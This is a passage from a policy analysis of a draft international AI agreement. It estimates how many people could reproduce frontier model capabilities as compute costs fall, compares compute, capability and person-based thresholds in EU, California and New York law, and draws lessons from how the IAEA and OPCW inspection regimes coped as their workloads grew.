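| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | No derivation |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Headcounts of ten companies, which add up to 896,000 |
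| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | 8 million users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 4.8 million students of a popular online course, 47 million professional software developers |

### The few who lead frontier projects

The interview remark came from David Luan, who then ran Amazon's AGI Lab. (Luan left in February 2026 and Amazon has since closed the lab, according to The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab*.) In August 2025, he estimated on The Verge's podcast Decoder how many people could plan and carry out the entire training of a frontier model. In the transcript, *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, he puts the number who could be trusted with a giant compute budget at "sub-150". He adds that another 500 or so would be very valuable on a team that already had enough of those leaders, so the total was probably under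 1,000.

This is one executive's offhand guess, and being trusted with a fortune is a much stricter test than being able to do the job. Luan also said that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier, and that newcomers from physics or quantitative finance contribute very quickly if they work beside a few veterans. A list of the top 150 people drawn up when a treaty was signed could therefore be badly out of date within a few years.

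Luan expects the field to grow, but thinks the best-funded projects will keep their teams small. Everyone on a team works on the same set of weights, so their decisions interfere with each other, and extra people soon get in the way. If that is right, some of the scarcity is of jobs rather than skill, and the estimate leaves out people who could do the work but have never had the chance.

### The wider groups

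The figure of 5,000 is only as reliable as the contributor lists behind it, which mix engineers with lawyers and part-time helpers. The conference figure is harder to assess because it comes without a derivation. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, puts total attendance at major AI conferences in 2025 at 101,120, including online participants. Somebody who went to three conferences presumably counts three times. About a third of the total attendance was at four conferences on robotics or computer vision, and many of those attendees may never have trained a language model. But many engineers at AI companies probably don't go to conferences.

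Samsung and Huawei account for more than half of the hardware total, and both also make phones and many other products. Scher and colleagues think there may be only a few thousand crucial hardware researchers. Hardware employees matter to a ban on designing better chips, but someone who runs a machine in a chip factory doesn't necessarily know how to train a model, so I would leave this group out of a count of people who could train one.

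The largest group is the least clearly defined. One person can have several Hugging Face accounts, many students never finish an online course, and most software developers have never trained a large model.

In 2026, Scher called tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the number of researchers relevant to frontier development. Scher based this estimate on a judgement about where to draw the line between these groups, not on a new count.

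An independent count gives a much larger number. The data company Zeki counts people who have produced AI research, datasets or models, and it found 220,520 in the United States in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The 21 countries in Stanford HAI's chart total about 523,000. The world total is probably well above that, because Zeki doesn't cover China, which published more AI papers in 2024 than either the United States or Europe. Many of these people specialise in subjects like healthcare or image processing and could not lead a frontier project, but a fair number could probably follow a published recipe for training a language model.

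### From inventing to copying

Luan's 150 and Scher's tens of thousands are estimates of how many people can advance the frontier, so they apply to a ban on research. For a capability threshold that somebody has already crossed, the relevant group expands to include those lower in the table as the compute requirement falls.

Scher expects rogue academics and researchers with few resources to make progress slowly, if at all, unless they find a new approach to AI. That seems right for new research, but less so for copying a result that is three years old.

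Many people already have much of the skill but lack the compute. Academics wrote 68% of the 2024 AI publications with known affiliations, according to Stanford HAI. Yet universities on their own produced only one of the notable models released in 2025, while companies produced 87. Even specialist AI companies can be short of compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Engineers at those two companies have trained strong models but may be unable to match a training run on Anthropic's scale until doing so takes much less compute.

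### An illustration with three rates

Suppose a leading model today took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train (the companies don't disclose the figures). The earlier formula, which takes the smaller of the number of skilled people and the number of staff that paying organisations could employ, gives a rough estimate of how many people could reproduce the model's capability now, in one year and in three years.

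The results are an illustration, not a forecast, and they depend on these assumptions:

- Developers rent H100s at $3 an hour and get half of their peak 8-bit speed, so the training run costs about $420 million today. Rents fall 1.49-fold a year.
- Required compute falls threefold a year in the slow case and tenfold in the middle case. In the fast case it falls 60-fold in the first year, thanks to a one-off saving from distillation, and tenfold a year after that.
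- Five organisations can afford the run today. Their number grows in proportion as the cost falls (*a* = 1).
- Organisations already employ the staff they need, so chips are the only extra cost. A fifth of the people are double-counted.
- Nobody publishes the model's weights, AI agents don't shrink the teams, and governments don't restrict chips or research.

The formula also takes a team size and a pool of skilled people for each scale of training. The team sizes below roughly follow the ranges inferred from author lists. Matching each scale to a pool is guesswork, since nobody has tested how many conference attendees could train a large model.

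| Compute needed | Team size | Pool of people with the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP or more | 300 | 5,000 (technical staff at top AI companies) |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP | 100 | 70,000 (conference attendees) |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | 20 | 500,000 (Zeki's authors and inventors) |

With these inputs, the capable workforce grows as follows.

| Case | FLOP needed | Rental cost | Organisations able to pay | Capable workforce |
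|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 × 10²⁶ | $420 million | 5 | 1,200 |
| Slow, after one year | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | $93 million | 22 | 5,000 |
| Slow, after three years | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | $4.7 million | 450 | 36,000 |
| Middle, after one year | 5 × 10²⁵ | $28 million | 75 | 6,000 |
| Middle, after three years | 5 × 10²³ | $126,000 | 16,500 | 265,000 |
| Fast, after one year | 8.3 × 10²⁴ | $4.7 million | 450 | 36,000 |
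| Fast, after three years | 8.3 × 10²² | $21,000 | 99,000 | 500,000 |

Today, money limits how many people could cross the line. About 5,000 people have the skill, but five organisations with teams of 300 could employ only 1,200 of them after allowing for overlap. A year later in the slow case, 22 organisations could employ slightly more than 5,000, so the number of skilled people becomes the limit. The relevant group widens from company staff to conference attendees within three years in the slow case and within one year in the other two. By the third year of the middle and fast cases, it includes anyone who has published AI research or built a model.

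In reality the workforce would grow more smoothly, because skill doesn't jump from one group to the next at exactly 10²⁶ or 10²⁴ FLOP.

The estimates depend heavily on the assumptions about money. With *a* = 0.5, the slow case reaches only about 3,800 people after three years instead of 36,000, and the middle case about 4,600 instead of 265,000. But that middle figure would mean that fewer than 300 organisations in the world could raise $126,000, which can't be right. Salaries are a more serious objection. If every project had to hire its team for a year at $330,000 a head, the middle case would reach about 6,000 people after three years. Universities and large companies already pay their researchers, so the true figure for the middle case presumably lies somewhere between 6,000 and 265,000.

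Other assumptions make the figures too low. If a developer published the weights, the workforce could jump immediately. AI agents might enable people outside the pools to take part, though each project would then need fewer people. If required compute kept falling 60-fold every year, the run would take only about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP after three years, which would add the millions of people with basic technical knowledge to the workforce, but the evidence on efficiency gives little reason to expect such a sustained decline.

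In the middle and fast cases, the run would also be below 10²⁴ FLOP after three years, and the draft treaty's training ban begins at that level. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft only requires developers to get approval and accept monitoring.

### Able and willing

Most of the people in these estimates would never try to break a treaty. Scher informally guesses that criminalizing frontier AI research would reduce the total effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Scher calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the ban would be enforced.

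Scher's guess is about research effort, so it is weak evidence about people who might copy an old result. Still, 1% of the 265,000 people in the middle case would be about 2,650, more than twice the capable workforce at the start. They would have to find one another, agree to take the risk and get hold of chips, so there would be far fewer projects than willing people. But if a deterrent works on 99% of people, it fails to deter 200 times as many when the workforce is 200 times larger.

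### What would improve the estimates

A survey of skills would help most with the middle of the range. Researchers could ask engineers how many chips their largest training run used, which parts of the work they did themselves, and whether they could repeat the run without their colleagues. Governments would need to conduct the survey before a ban came into force, because afterwards people would have good reason to understate what they know.

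Payroll records could separate people who train models from those who sell them, though job titles at AI companies are often vague. Visa records are less promising because they only cover people who move between countries, and Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. Counting doctorates would also miss many people, since only 42% of the American authors and inventors in Zeki's data have one.

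The most direct evidence would come from asking teams to reproduce a known result. An experimenter could recruit teams from AI companies, universities and ordinary software firms, then give each the same published papers and the same compute. The success rate for each background would replace guesses about the scale of training each group could manage. At $3 per chip-hour, fifty teams could each do a 10²² FLOP run for about $420,000 in total. A 10²⁴ FLOP run would cost about $830,000 per team, so a trial at that scale could probably include only a few teams. Each trial would also teach participants to do work that a treaty might later forbid, so an inspectorate would want to keep a record of who took part.

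## Legal and treaty texts: thresholds set in compute, in capability or by a person's work

An agreement could decide whom to cover by using a record of who has trained large models. Most existing rules depend instead on how much compute a model took to train. That suits laws aimed at a few leading companies but works less well for an agreement meant to keep everyone below a particular capability.

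### The compute lines now in law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51* (European Commission, text as of July 2026), regulators presume that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, so the rule is based on capability, with compute as a shortcut for applying it.

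The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware among the reasons to do so. But Ansari points out that the Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically, and cites researchers who want to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that EU governments had also urged an update and that the Commission hadn't committed to one.

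The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) sets a compute threshold ten times higher. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer", and one with annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" with heavier duties. These duties are already in effect, according to the National Law Review. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

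New York's RAISE Act will have the same two thresholds when it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an earlier version also used compute to decide which developers counted as large, but an amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test. The text from the New York State Legislature requires a new state office to report every year from 2028 and include any changes it recommends. It also exempts universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

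In both states, the heaviest duties will probably never apply to most of the developers who enter the field as compute requirements fall, because they will need far fewer than 10²⁶ operations and earn far less than $500 million. California's legislators seem to have anticipated this, writing in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

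The yearly reviews are unlikely to solve this problem, because the California department must recommend definitions that fit models and developers at the frontier. As the leading companies' training runs grow, the department will probably recommend a higher compute threshold, whereas a treaty meant to restrict a fixed capability would need a lower one as the compute required for that capability falls.

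The rules also differ on models built from other models. Both state laws add the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. But a company becomes a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A small team that fine-tunes somebody else's published model therefore seems to fall outside both laws, however capable the result. The European Commission's guidelines are stricter about this. They set 10²³ FLOP as the threshold for a general-purpose model, and developers of a distilled or compressed version must include the original model's compute, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge.

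### The draft agreement's numbers

Proposals for international agreements mostly set lower thresholds than these laws. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews such proposals and finds thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, the strictest proposal would in four years allow roughly the capability that the loosest allows today.

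The draft by Scher and colleagues has four limits.

| Activity | Limit | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training run | 10²² FLOP | Needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Keeping connected AI chips | 16 H100-equivalents | Owner must declare the chips and keep them in a monitored facility |

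The separate limit for older models exists because developers have already published the weights of many powerful ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025. They think governments can prevent large modifications to the published models but can't stop people from using them.

Small modifications would remain legal without approval. The run that produced s1, the reasoning model described earlier, used about 1/4,000 of the 10²³ FLOP limit. VibeThinker-1.5B took far more compute, but its 3,900 chip-hours come to only about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP if the chips ran at half their peak speed.

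### Who could change them

A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would propose changes to the limits. The Executive Council above it would initially have only two members, the United States and China, and either could veto a change. The agency could also test models trained within the limits to find out whether the limits are still low enough.

If waiting would create a security risk, the agency's Director-General can, without anyone's approval, immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of chip cluster that owners must declare, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so one objection from the United States or China would restore the old rule. The draft doesn't specify whether the Director-General could then impose the same change again.

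If required compute falls tenfold a year, it drops by about 17% in 30 days, so this procedure is fast enough for ordinary progress. A sudden breakthrough would be harder to handle. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to Transformers alone cut required compute 7.2-fold. After a discovery like that, the two governments would have a month to agree on a much stricter limit, perhaps while their scientists still disagreed about the size of the gain.

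Changes to the agreement's main text, as opposed to its technical limits, would need consensus on the council. All parties would meet every three years to review the agreement. The compute required for a given capability could fall 1,000-fold between two of those meetings, so the technical agency would have to make nearly all the adjustments.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by what they can do, but they set the limit in compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and they want to stop dangerous models from existing. Once a dangerous model exists, officials have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another.

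### One capability under four rules

In the earlier illustration of expert estimates, a leading model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and about 1,200 people could reproduce its capability today. If required compute falls tenfold a year, the same capability will take 5 × 10²³ FLOP in three years, and about 265,000 people could reach it. Suppose governments want a rule that covers all of these people.

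The table compares four rules under the same assumptions about money, teams and skills. It counts people as covered by a rule if they could train a model that the rule applies to. Real laws would reach far fewer people, because most of those counted will never try to train such a model.

| Rule | Compute line after three years | Covered today | Covered after three years | Able to reach the capability but missed |
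|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line fixed at today's requirement | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,200 | 4,000 | 261,000 |
| Compute line lowered tenfold each year | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 1,200 | 265,000 | None, if tenfold is the true rate |
| Capability line fixed at the model's level | None | 1,200 | 265,000 | None, if tests are accurate |
| Line at a tenth of the largest run so far | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 4,000 | About 4,000 | About 261,000 |

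A threshold fixed in compute still covers a growing workforce, because cheaper chips raise the number of organisations that can afford a training run of that size from five to about 16. But it soon misses nearly everyone able to build a model that reaches the danger level, since they need only a thousandth of that compute. It covers few people needlessly, because by the third year any general-purpose model trained with that much compute should be well past the danger level. The main exceptions would be people training specialised models, such as large video generators.

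A compute threshold that officials lower each year can keep pace, but only if they guess the rate correctly. Suppose they lower it tenfold a year when required compute is falling threefold. After three years the rule covers 265,000 people, of whom only 36,000 could reach the capability, and it restricts the other 229,000 needlessly. If officials instead lower it threefold a year when required compute is falling tenfold, the rule misses 229,000 people who could reach the capability. Estimates of the rate vary so widely that either mistake seems quite possible. Even with the right rate, the rule would also cover people using old methods or training harmless models of the same size.

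Officials also can't keep lowering the compute threshold indefinitely. Three yearly tenfold cuts would take the draft agreement's ban from 10²⁴ to 10²¹ FLOP, which sixteen H100s can perform in less than a day. The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall 1,000-fold if reaching the banned amount with them is still to take about two years. That would put the limit at about a sixtieth of one H100, less than the power of an ordinary gaming card. Scher and colleagues make much the same argument for restricting research, since they regard monitoring people's home computers as undesirable even if it were possible.

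The capability line covers the right 265,000 people by definition. It also covers anyone who pushes a published model across the threshold with a little fine-tuning, which the compute lines would miss. But inspectors can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so they would have to guess which people could build one. The rule would probably miss developers who hide their models instead of submitting them for testing. If the test measures the wrong thing, the rule will also catch developers of harmless models.

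The relative line rises with the largest training run. If that run also takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today and grows fivefold a year, the line reaches about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three years. The covered workforce stays roughly constant, consistent with the forecast described earlier that the number of models near the top will hardly change. The rule is too broad at first, because about 2,800 of the 4,000 people it covers could train a model with a tenth of the largest run's compute but couldn't yet match the largest model's capability today. After about seven months, the line exceeds the compute needed for that capability, and from then on people can reach it without being covered.

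California's reviews would tend to turn a fixed compute threshold into a relative one, because they are meant to keep the law focused on the frontier. The draft agreement more closely resembles the second rule, but it uses tests of actual models instead of a fixed yearly schedule. The EU could follow either approach, because the Commission can raise the compute threshold for large models and still designate a small one.

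### Rules that cover people by their work

Governments can also apply rules directly to people, regardless of which models they are training now. The draft agreement covers researchers who "have previously worked in restricted research topics" or who now work in adjacent areas.

A list based on past work keeps growing even if the thresholds stay the same, because people remain on it after they leave the work. This would happen under the draft agreement even if everyone obeyed it, because the agency would prohibit only some restricted research and let the rest continue under monitoring as controlled work. Suppose controlled projects always employ 5,000 people, and newcomers fill a tenth of the jobs each year. The list starts with 5,000 names and gains 500 a year. After ten years it has 10,000 names, minus those of people who have died, while 5,000 people are doing the work.

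The list can also grow suddenly. If the agency widens the definition of restricted research, everyone who has ever worked on the added subject qualifies, including people who left the field years ago. The Director-General's emergency power extends to this definition, so a decision about a technical subject could add thousands of people overnight. Narrowing the definition would remove names, but the draft sets no date after which a person's past work stops counting.

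An expiry date would keep the list manageable, but an inspectorate that dropped people after ten years might drop some who had become more able to break the ban. Knowledge goes stale, so somebody who left an AI company ten years ago may have little to offer a frontier project. Staleness matters much less for a fixed capability, because a method that was good enough to reach it in 2026 will still be good enough in 2036, when the chips needed to use it will probably cost less.

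However long it grows, the list would still miss newcomers with no relevant job history, like the Brown students who reproduced GPT-2.

The whistleblower protections that SB 53 added in California depend instead on a person's current job. They cover employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. People drop out of this group when they leave or change roles, so it doesn't build up over time. The group is also small and wouldn't usually include an engineer who keeps the chips running during training, though California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations. Staff at a company that reached the same capability with less than 10²⁶ operations would get none of the new protections.

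The draft agreement would protect a much wider group, including contractors, suppliers, officials and anyone else with relevant information, as well as family members at risk. The wider scope makes sense because the purpose here is to let people report violations safely. Protecting a cooling technician has little downside, whereas listing the same technician for repeated interviews would use up inspectors' time and intrude on somebody who couldn't train a model.

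A state can also base restrictions on nationality. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department introduced export rules that required "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips at certain plants in China, even when no American equipment was involved. The term includes citizens, permanent residents and anyone physically in the United States. The rules apply to help a person currently gives, so an engineer who stops giving it is no longer affected. A state can use such rules to restrict its own experts abroad, but they do not restrict an equally skilled engineer from a country with no such rule.

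Newspapers reported in early 2025 that the Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, and that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. These restrictions seem to have been informal instructions rather than a published rule, so outsiders can't tell exactly whom they covered. Such restrictions would conflict with a treaty that relied on interviews in neutral countries, or on whistleblowers who might need to seek asylum abroad.

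### Compute lines or capability lines

A developer can usually tell before training whether a compute threshold will apply, because the planned number of chips and the length of the run give a good estimate of total FLOP. The California Legislature told the Department of Technology to favour definitions that people can apply in advance and outsiders can verify. A numerical threshold also leaves less room for dispute. Scher and colleagues compare their limits to the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

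Supporters of capability thresholds can reply that a compute threshold is stable only as a number, because the models that developers can train just below it become more capable every year. Compute measurements are also less reliable than they appear, since regulators rely on figures that companies report themselves, as Ansari notes.

A capability threshold measures the danger more directly, so it seems like the better definition of a violation in a treaty meant to prevent a particular capability.

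The objection to relying on capability thresholds alone is that nobody can yet measure capabilities well enough. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a test's prompts can significantly change the result, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has warned that its evaluations can't certify a model as safe. They also describe Righetti's argument that a model that can't do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can isn't necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology, for example, is very different from helping a novice make a weapon.

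Shifting the burden of proof could fix some of this. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposals the review covers, want developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe, so that regulators don't have to prove it dangerous. That would help with companies that apply for permission, but not with covert groups, which would never submit the evidence.

The objection that capabilities are unpredictable before training is also weaker once somebody has reached the capability. A developer who repeats a known recipe will probably get a similar model, and inspectors can examine the recipe beforehand. The draft agreement already limits training runs above 10²² FLOP to methods on an approved list and requires inspectors to check the code before they allow training to start. A new method would need separate approval, even if it saved very little compute.

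No such checks apply below 10²² FLOP. The technical agency could lower that limit once it found in tests that smaller runs were becoming dangerous, but by then some dangerous models would already exist.

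## The inspection record: the IAEA and OPCW as their workloads grew

An agreement that covers more people every year needs more inspectors or a way to manage with the ones it has. Two inspectorates have faced a milder version of this problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that industrial plants don't produce chemical weapons.

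### The nuclear agency's workload

The IAEA calls its checks safeguards and measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) defines one significant quantity as roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 10 tonnes for natural uranium.

The 2018 figures below come from the American Nuclear Society, those for 2022 from the IAEA's *Nuclear Verification*, and those for 2023 from an IAEA summary. "Sites" are nuclear facilities plus other places that hold nuclear material.

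| | 2018 | 2022 | 2023 | Change, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States with safeguards agreements | 183 | 189 | 190 | +4% |
| Sites under safeguards | 1,314 | 1,353 | 1,367 | +4% |
| Significant quantities | 212,814 | 230,754 | 235,939 | +11% |
| Verifications in the field | 3,011 | 2,975 | 3,136 | +4% |
| Days in the field | 13,612 | 14,066 | 14,302 | +5% |

The amount of material grew about 2% a year and the number of sites less than 1%. *IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019* (Davenport, 2020) puts the growth in material in 2019 at over 8%, but the totals for 2018 and 2019 imply about 1.7%. The number of verifications has fluctuated more than it has grown. It rose from 2,843 in 2017 to 3,011 in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, and was just under 3,000 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on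 innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

The amount of nuclear material can grow without adding to inspectors' work. For example, when a power station adds spent fuel to a storage pond already under camera surveillance, inspectors have no new place to visit.

An undated IAEA brochure lists a core group of over 275 inspectors serving 190 states. If the agency had 275 in both 2018 and 2023, the average inspector in 2018 was responsible for 4.8 sites and 774 significant quantities, and spent about 50 days in the field, including travel and rest. In 2023 the averages were 5.0 sites, 858 significant quantities and 52 days. Field time per site hardly changed, at a little over ten days a year.

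The IAEA's regular safeguards budget was €162 million in 2023. The American Nuclear Society's list for 2018 gives a figure of 138.6 million, which is probably the same budget in euros. If so, the budget grew by 17% while prices in the euro area rose by about 19%, so the agency had slightly less to spend in real terms. Since the mid-1980s, the largest contributors have wanted the budget to rise only with inflation. Member states gave another €28 million for safeguards in 2023, but the agency can't use such contributions to pay for inspections directly.

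The IAEA has therefore had to cover about 4% more sites and 11% more material in five years with roughly constant resources.

### Watching sites without visiting them

The IAEA copes with its growing workload partly by leaving equipment at the sites it inspects. Inspectors put seals on containers and machines, and a broken seal shows that someone has opened or used them since the last visit. Cameras record what happens between visits. Online monitors inside enrichment plants detect whether the operator has changed the declared process, as Georgia Tech describes. In 2023 the agency checked 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 cameras.

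Some of this equipment sends its data to Vienna, which reduces the need for inspectors to travel. The number of facilities that the agency monitors remotely rose from 137 in 2018 to 165 in 2023, even though the number of cameras fell. The IAEA estimated that remote monitoring saved about 277 person-days of inspection in 2010, a useful amount, but small compared with a yearly total of well over 10,000 days in the field. The agency also bought over 2,800 satellite images in 2025, up from 1,768 in 2023. It has begun to use AI, which Australia's representative welcomed in *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026) as a way to make safeguards more efficient.

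Inspectors can also make their visits hard to predict. At some plants, they replace part of the regular schedule with random visits at short notice. Suppose they can visit a quarter of all sites each year. If they follow a fixed rota, an operator who has just had a visit knows that nobody will come for nearly four years. If they choose sites at random each year, the operator never knows when it is safe to start a violation, and the chance of at least one visit during a three-year violation is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%.

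The IAEA also gets others to do part of the work. National authorities keep the accounts of nuclear material and the IAEA audits those accounts, so a badly run national authority takes up more of the agency's time. In *Viewpoint*, Madden, an evaluator at the agency, explains that the IAEA now asks companies to allow for cameras and seals when they design a plant, because adding them later is expensive.

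Most of these methods work because nuclear material stays where its owner puts it. An AI inspectorate could use much the same equipment to monitor chips in a data centre, but not to track what engineers know.

### Judging a whole state instead of each facility

The biggest change was in how the agency decides where to inspect. It used to apply fixed criteria to each type of facility, so two similar reactors got similar inspections wherever they were. Then in 1991 inspectors found that Iraq had built a secret nuclear programme alongside the one it had declared. Von Knebel points out in *Case Study* that Iraq was, in theory, fully compliant by the standards of 1990. The agency had checked whether declarations were correct, but not whether they were complete.

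In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The agency now combines everything it knows about a state, including the state's own declarations, inspection results, satellite images and published research. It writes a safeguards approach for that state and a plan for each year, carries out the checks, and draws a conclusion about the state as a whole. By the end of 2019 it had written these approaches for 131 states, which held 97% of the nuclear material in states with comprehensive safeguards agreements.

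If the agency finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared activity, it can conclude that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. After reaching this "broader conclusion", it can inspect declared sites less often under what it calls integrated safeguards. At some power stations, it checks spent fuel once a year instead of every quarter.

It isn't clear how much time this saves. A regression on the agency's figures for 1980 to 2022 links each extra state under integrated safeguards with about 176 fewer person-days of inspection a year. A saving that large is hard to believe. Across the 67 such states the IAEA counted in 2019, it would total almost 12,000 person-days, not far short of all the agency's field time. The 67 also include Andorra, Monaco and the Holy See, which never needed much inspection. Some saving is plausible, but much of the estimated effect probably comes from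 other changes over the same years.

As von Knebel explains, a shared set of rules had made safeguards politically neutral, and some critics accused the agency of overreaching when it began to treat countries differently under the new approach. It is harder for a government to check a judgement based on everything the agency knows than to check whether its reactor got the same number of inspections as its neighbour's.

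*The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (2015) records a series of consultations, after which the IAEA sent its board a long clarification. In it, the IAEA (2014) promised to keep an open dialogue with states and report on progress. Elsewhere, the agency argues that looking at the whole state lets it account for relevant differences, such as how well the national authority controls nuclear material. The European Union still supports this approach but has asked for more information as the agency develops it (*EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026).

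Both sides have a point. It makes sense to spend less time on a country with an open record than on one that has hidden things before. But the saving depends on discretion, and governments have to trust the people who exercise it. An AI inspectorate that chose which researchers to interview based on its judgment of their countries would probably face the same complaint.

Judging completeness is also slow. In 2019, the agency was still evaluating whether 62 states with an Additional Protocol had undeclared material or activities. The backlog has barely changed since then. It was 61 states in 2024, according to the IAEA, and 63 in 2025, according to a European Union statement. Some of these states joined the protocol recently, and war or lack of access has delayed the evaluation of others, so a staff shortage alone doesn't explain the backlog.

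### Where coverage has fallen short

The agency's officials regularly warn about the pressure. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) opens by noting that the effort needed to meet the agency's legal obligations keeps increasing. In 2026, the head of safeguards, Massimo Aparo, called the agency's working environment more "financially strained than ever before". Officials who depend on member states for money have a reason to give such warnings, but the budget figures support them.

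The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave the IAEA extra duties, such as monitoring centrifuge parts in storage. The agency set up a new office for this work and staffed it mostly from other parts of the department, without permanently replacing the people who moved. In 2021 its inspectors spent 2,136 days in pandemic quarantine, over 14% of that year's time in the field. They drove across Europe and chartered planes to reach some sites.

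None of this is a clear case of the IAEA missing a violation because it had too few inspectors. Its known gaps have other causes, including an exemption that the agency devised to save effort. This exemption, the small quantities protocol, has had a standard text since 1974 and suspends most safeguards procedures in a state with little or no nuclear material. In 2023, 100 of the 190 states with safeguards agreements had such a protocol.

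Under the original text, a state didn't have to give the agency even an initial list of its material, so inspectors had little way to check whether it still deserved the exemption. In 2005 the agency's board called this a weakness and approved a stricter version, which is not open to any state that has or plans a nuclear facility. But each state has to accept the change, and fifteen still had the old text in 2024. The agency no longer draws any conclusion about such states. Saudi Arabia didn't give up its protocol until 2024.

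The draft AI treaty's exemption for clusters of up to sixteen H100s could become outdated in the same way. However, the treaty's technical agency could tighten that limit far faster than the IAEA has replaced its old protocols.

The other large gaps come from war and from governments that refuse access. More staff would not have helped in North Korea, where the agency has done no verification since April 2009, or in Iran, where it stopped all field work in February 2026 because of the conflict there (IAEA, 2026). By June it had resumed one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power station. In mid-November inspectors still had no access to key Iranian facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

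### Sampling the chemical industry

The OPCW is a closer match for AI because it monitors a large civilian industry with many small sites. Over 80 countries have plants that it may inspect, according to Diplomat Magazine's *The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) today* (2015), and by 2015 it had completed 3,000 industry inspections. It used to plan 241 inspections a year, but for 2024 and 2025 it planned only 200. Of these, 130 were at plants that make ordinary organic chemicals rather than those on the treaty's control lists. Such plants matter because some could switch to making weapons.

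The system starts with declarations. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes rules under which British companies, universities and public bodies supply information every year and the government passes it to the OPCW. A plant becomes subject to inspection once it handles enough of a chemical. The limits listed by India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention range from 10 kilograms a year for one especially dangerous group of chemicals to 200 tonnes for ordinary organic ones.

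The OPCW can't visit every plant above these limits. It inspects those with more dangerous chemicals more often and picks most of the others by a lottery weighted by what it knows about each plant and where the plant is. The convention caps inspections of the two lowest-risk categories at 20 a year in any one country, so in a country with 1,000 such plants, the average one has at most a 2% chance of a visit in a given year.

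Suppose the world has 5,000 inspectable plants, which is about the right order of magnitude. At 200 inspections a year, the average plant gets a visit once every 25 years. If every plant had the same 4% chance of a visit each year, a given plant would have a 66% chance (0.96¹⁰) of going ten years without one. Inspectors would visit a plant with dangerous chemicals much sooner, and an ordinary plant would probably wait longer than average.

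Sampling at this rate can still deter an established company, which would lose a great deal if inspectors found something. It does little about secret plants, because the lottery includes only declared ones. The convention allows challenge inspections for secret plants, in which one country asks the OPCW to inspect a suspicious site in another, but no country has ever requested one. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that formal challenges tend to go unused when the suspect has a powerful protector. They want an AI treaty to trigger inspections automatically when monitoring shows unusual use of compute, so that no government has to make an accusation.

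An automatic trigger would help with large clusters, whose power use or chip purchases might stand out, but it is hard to see what would trigger an inspection of five people with sixteen chips.

### An inspector at every site

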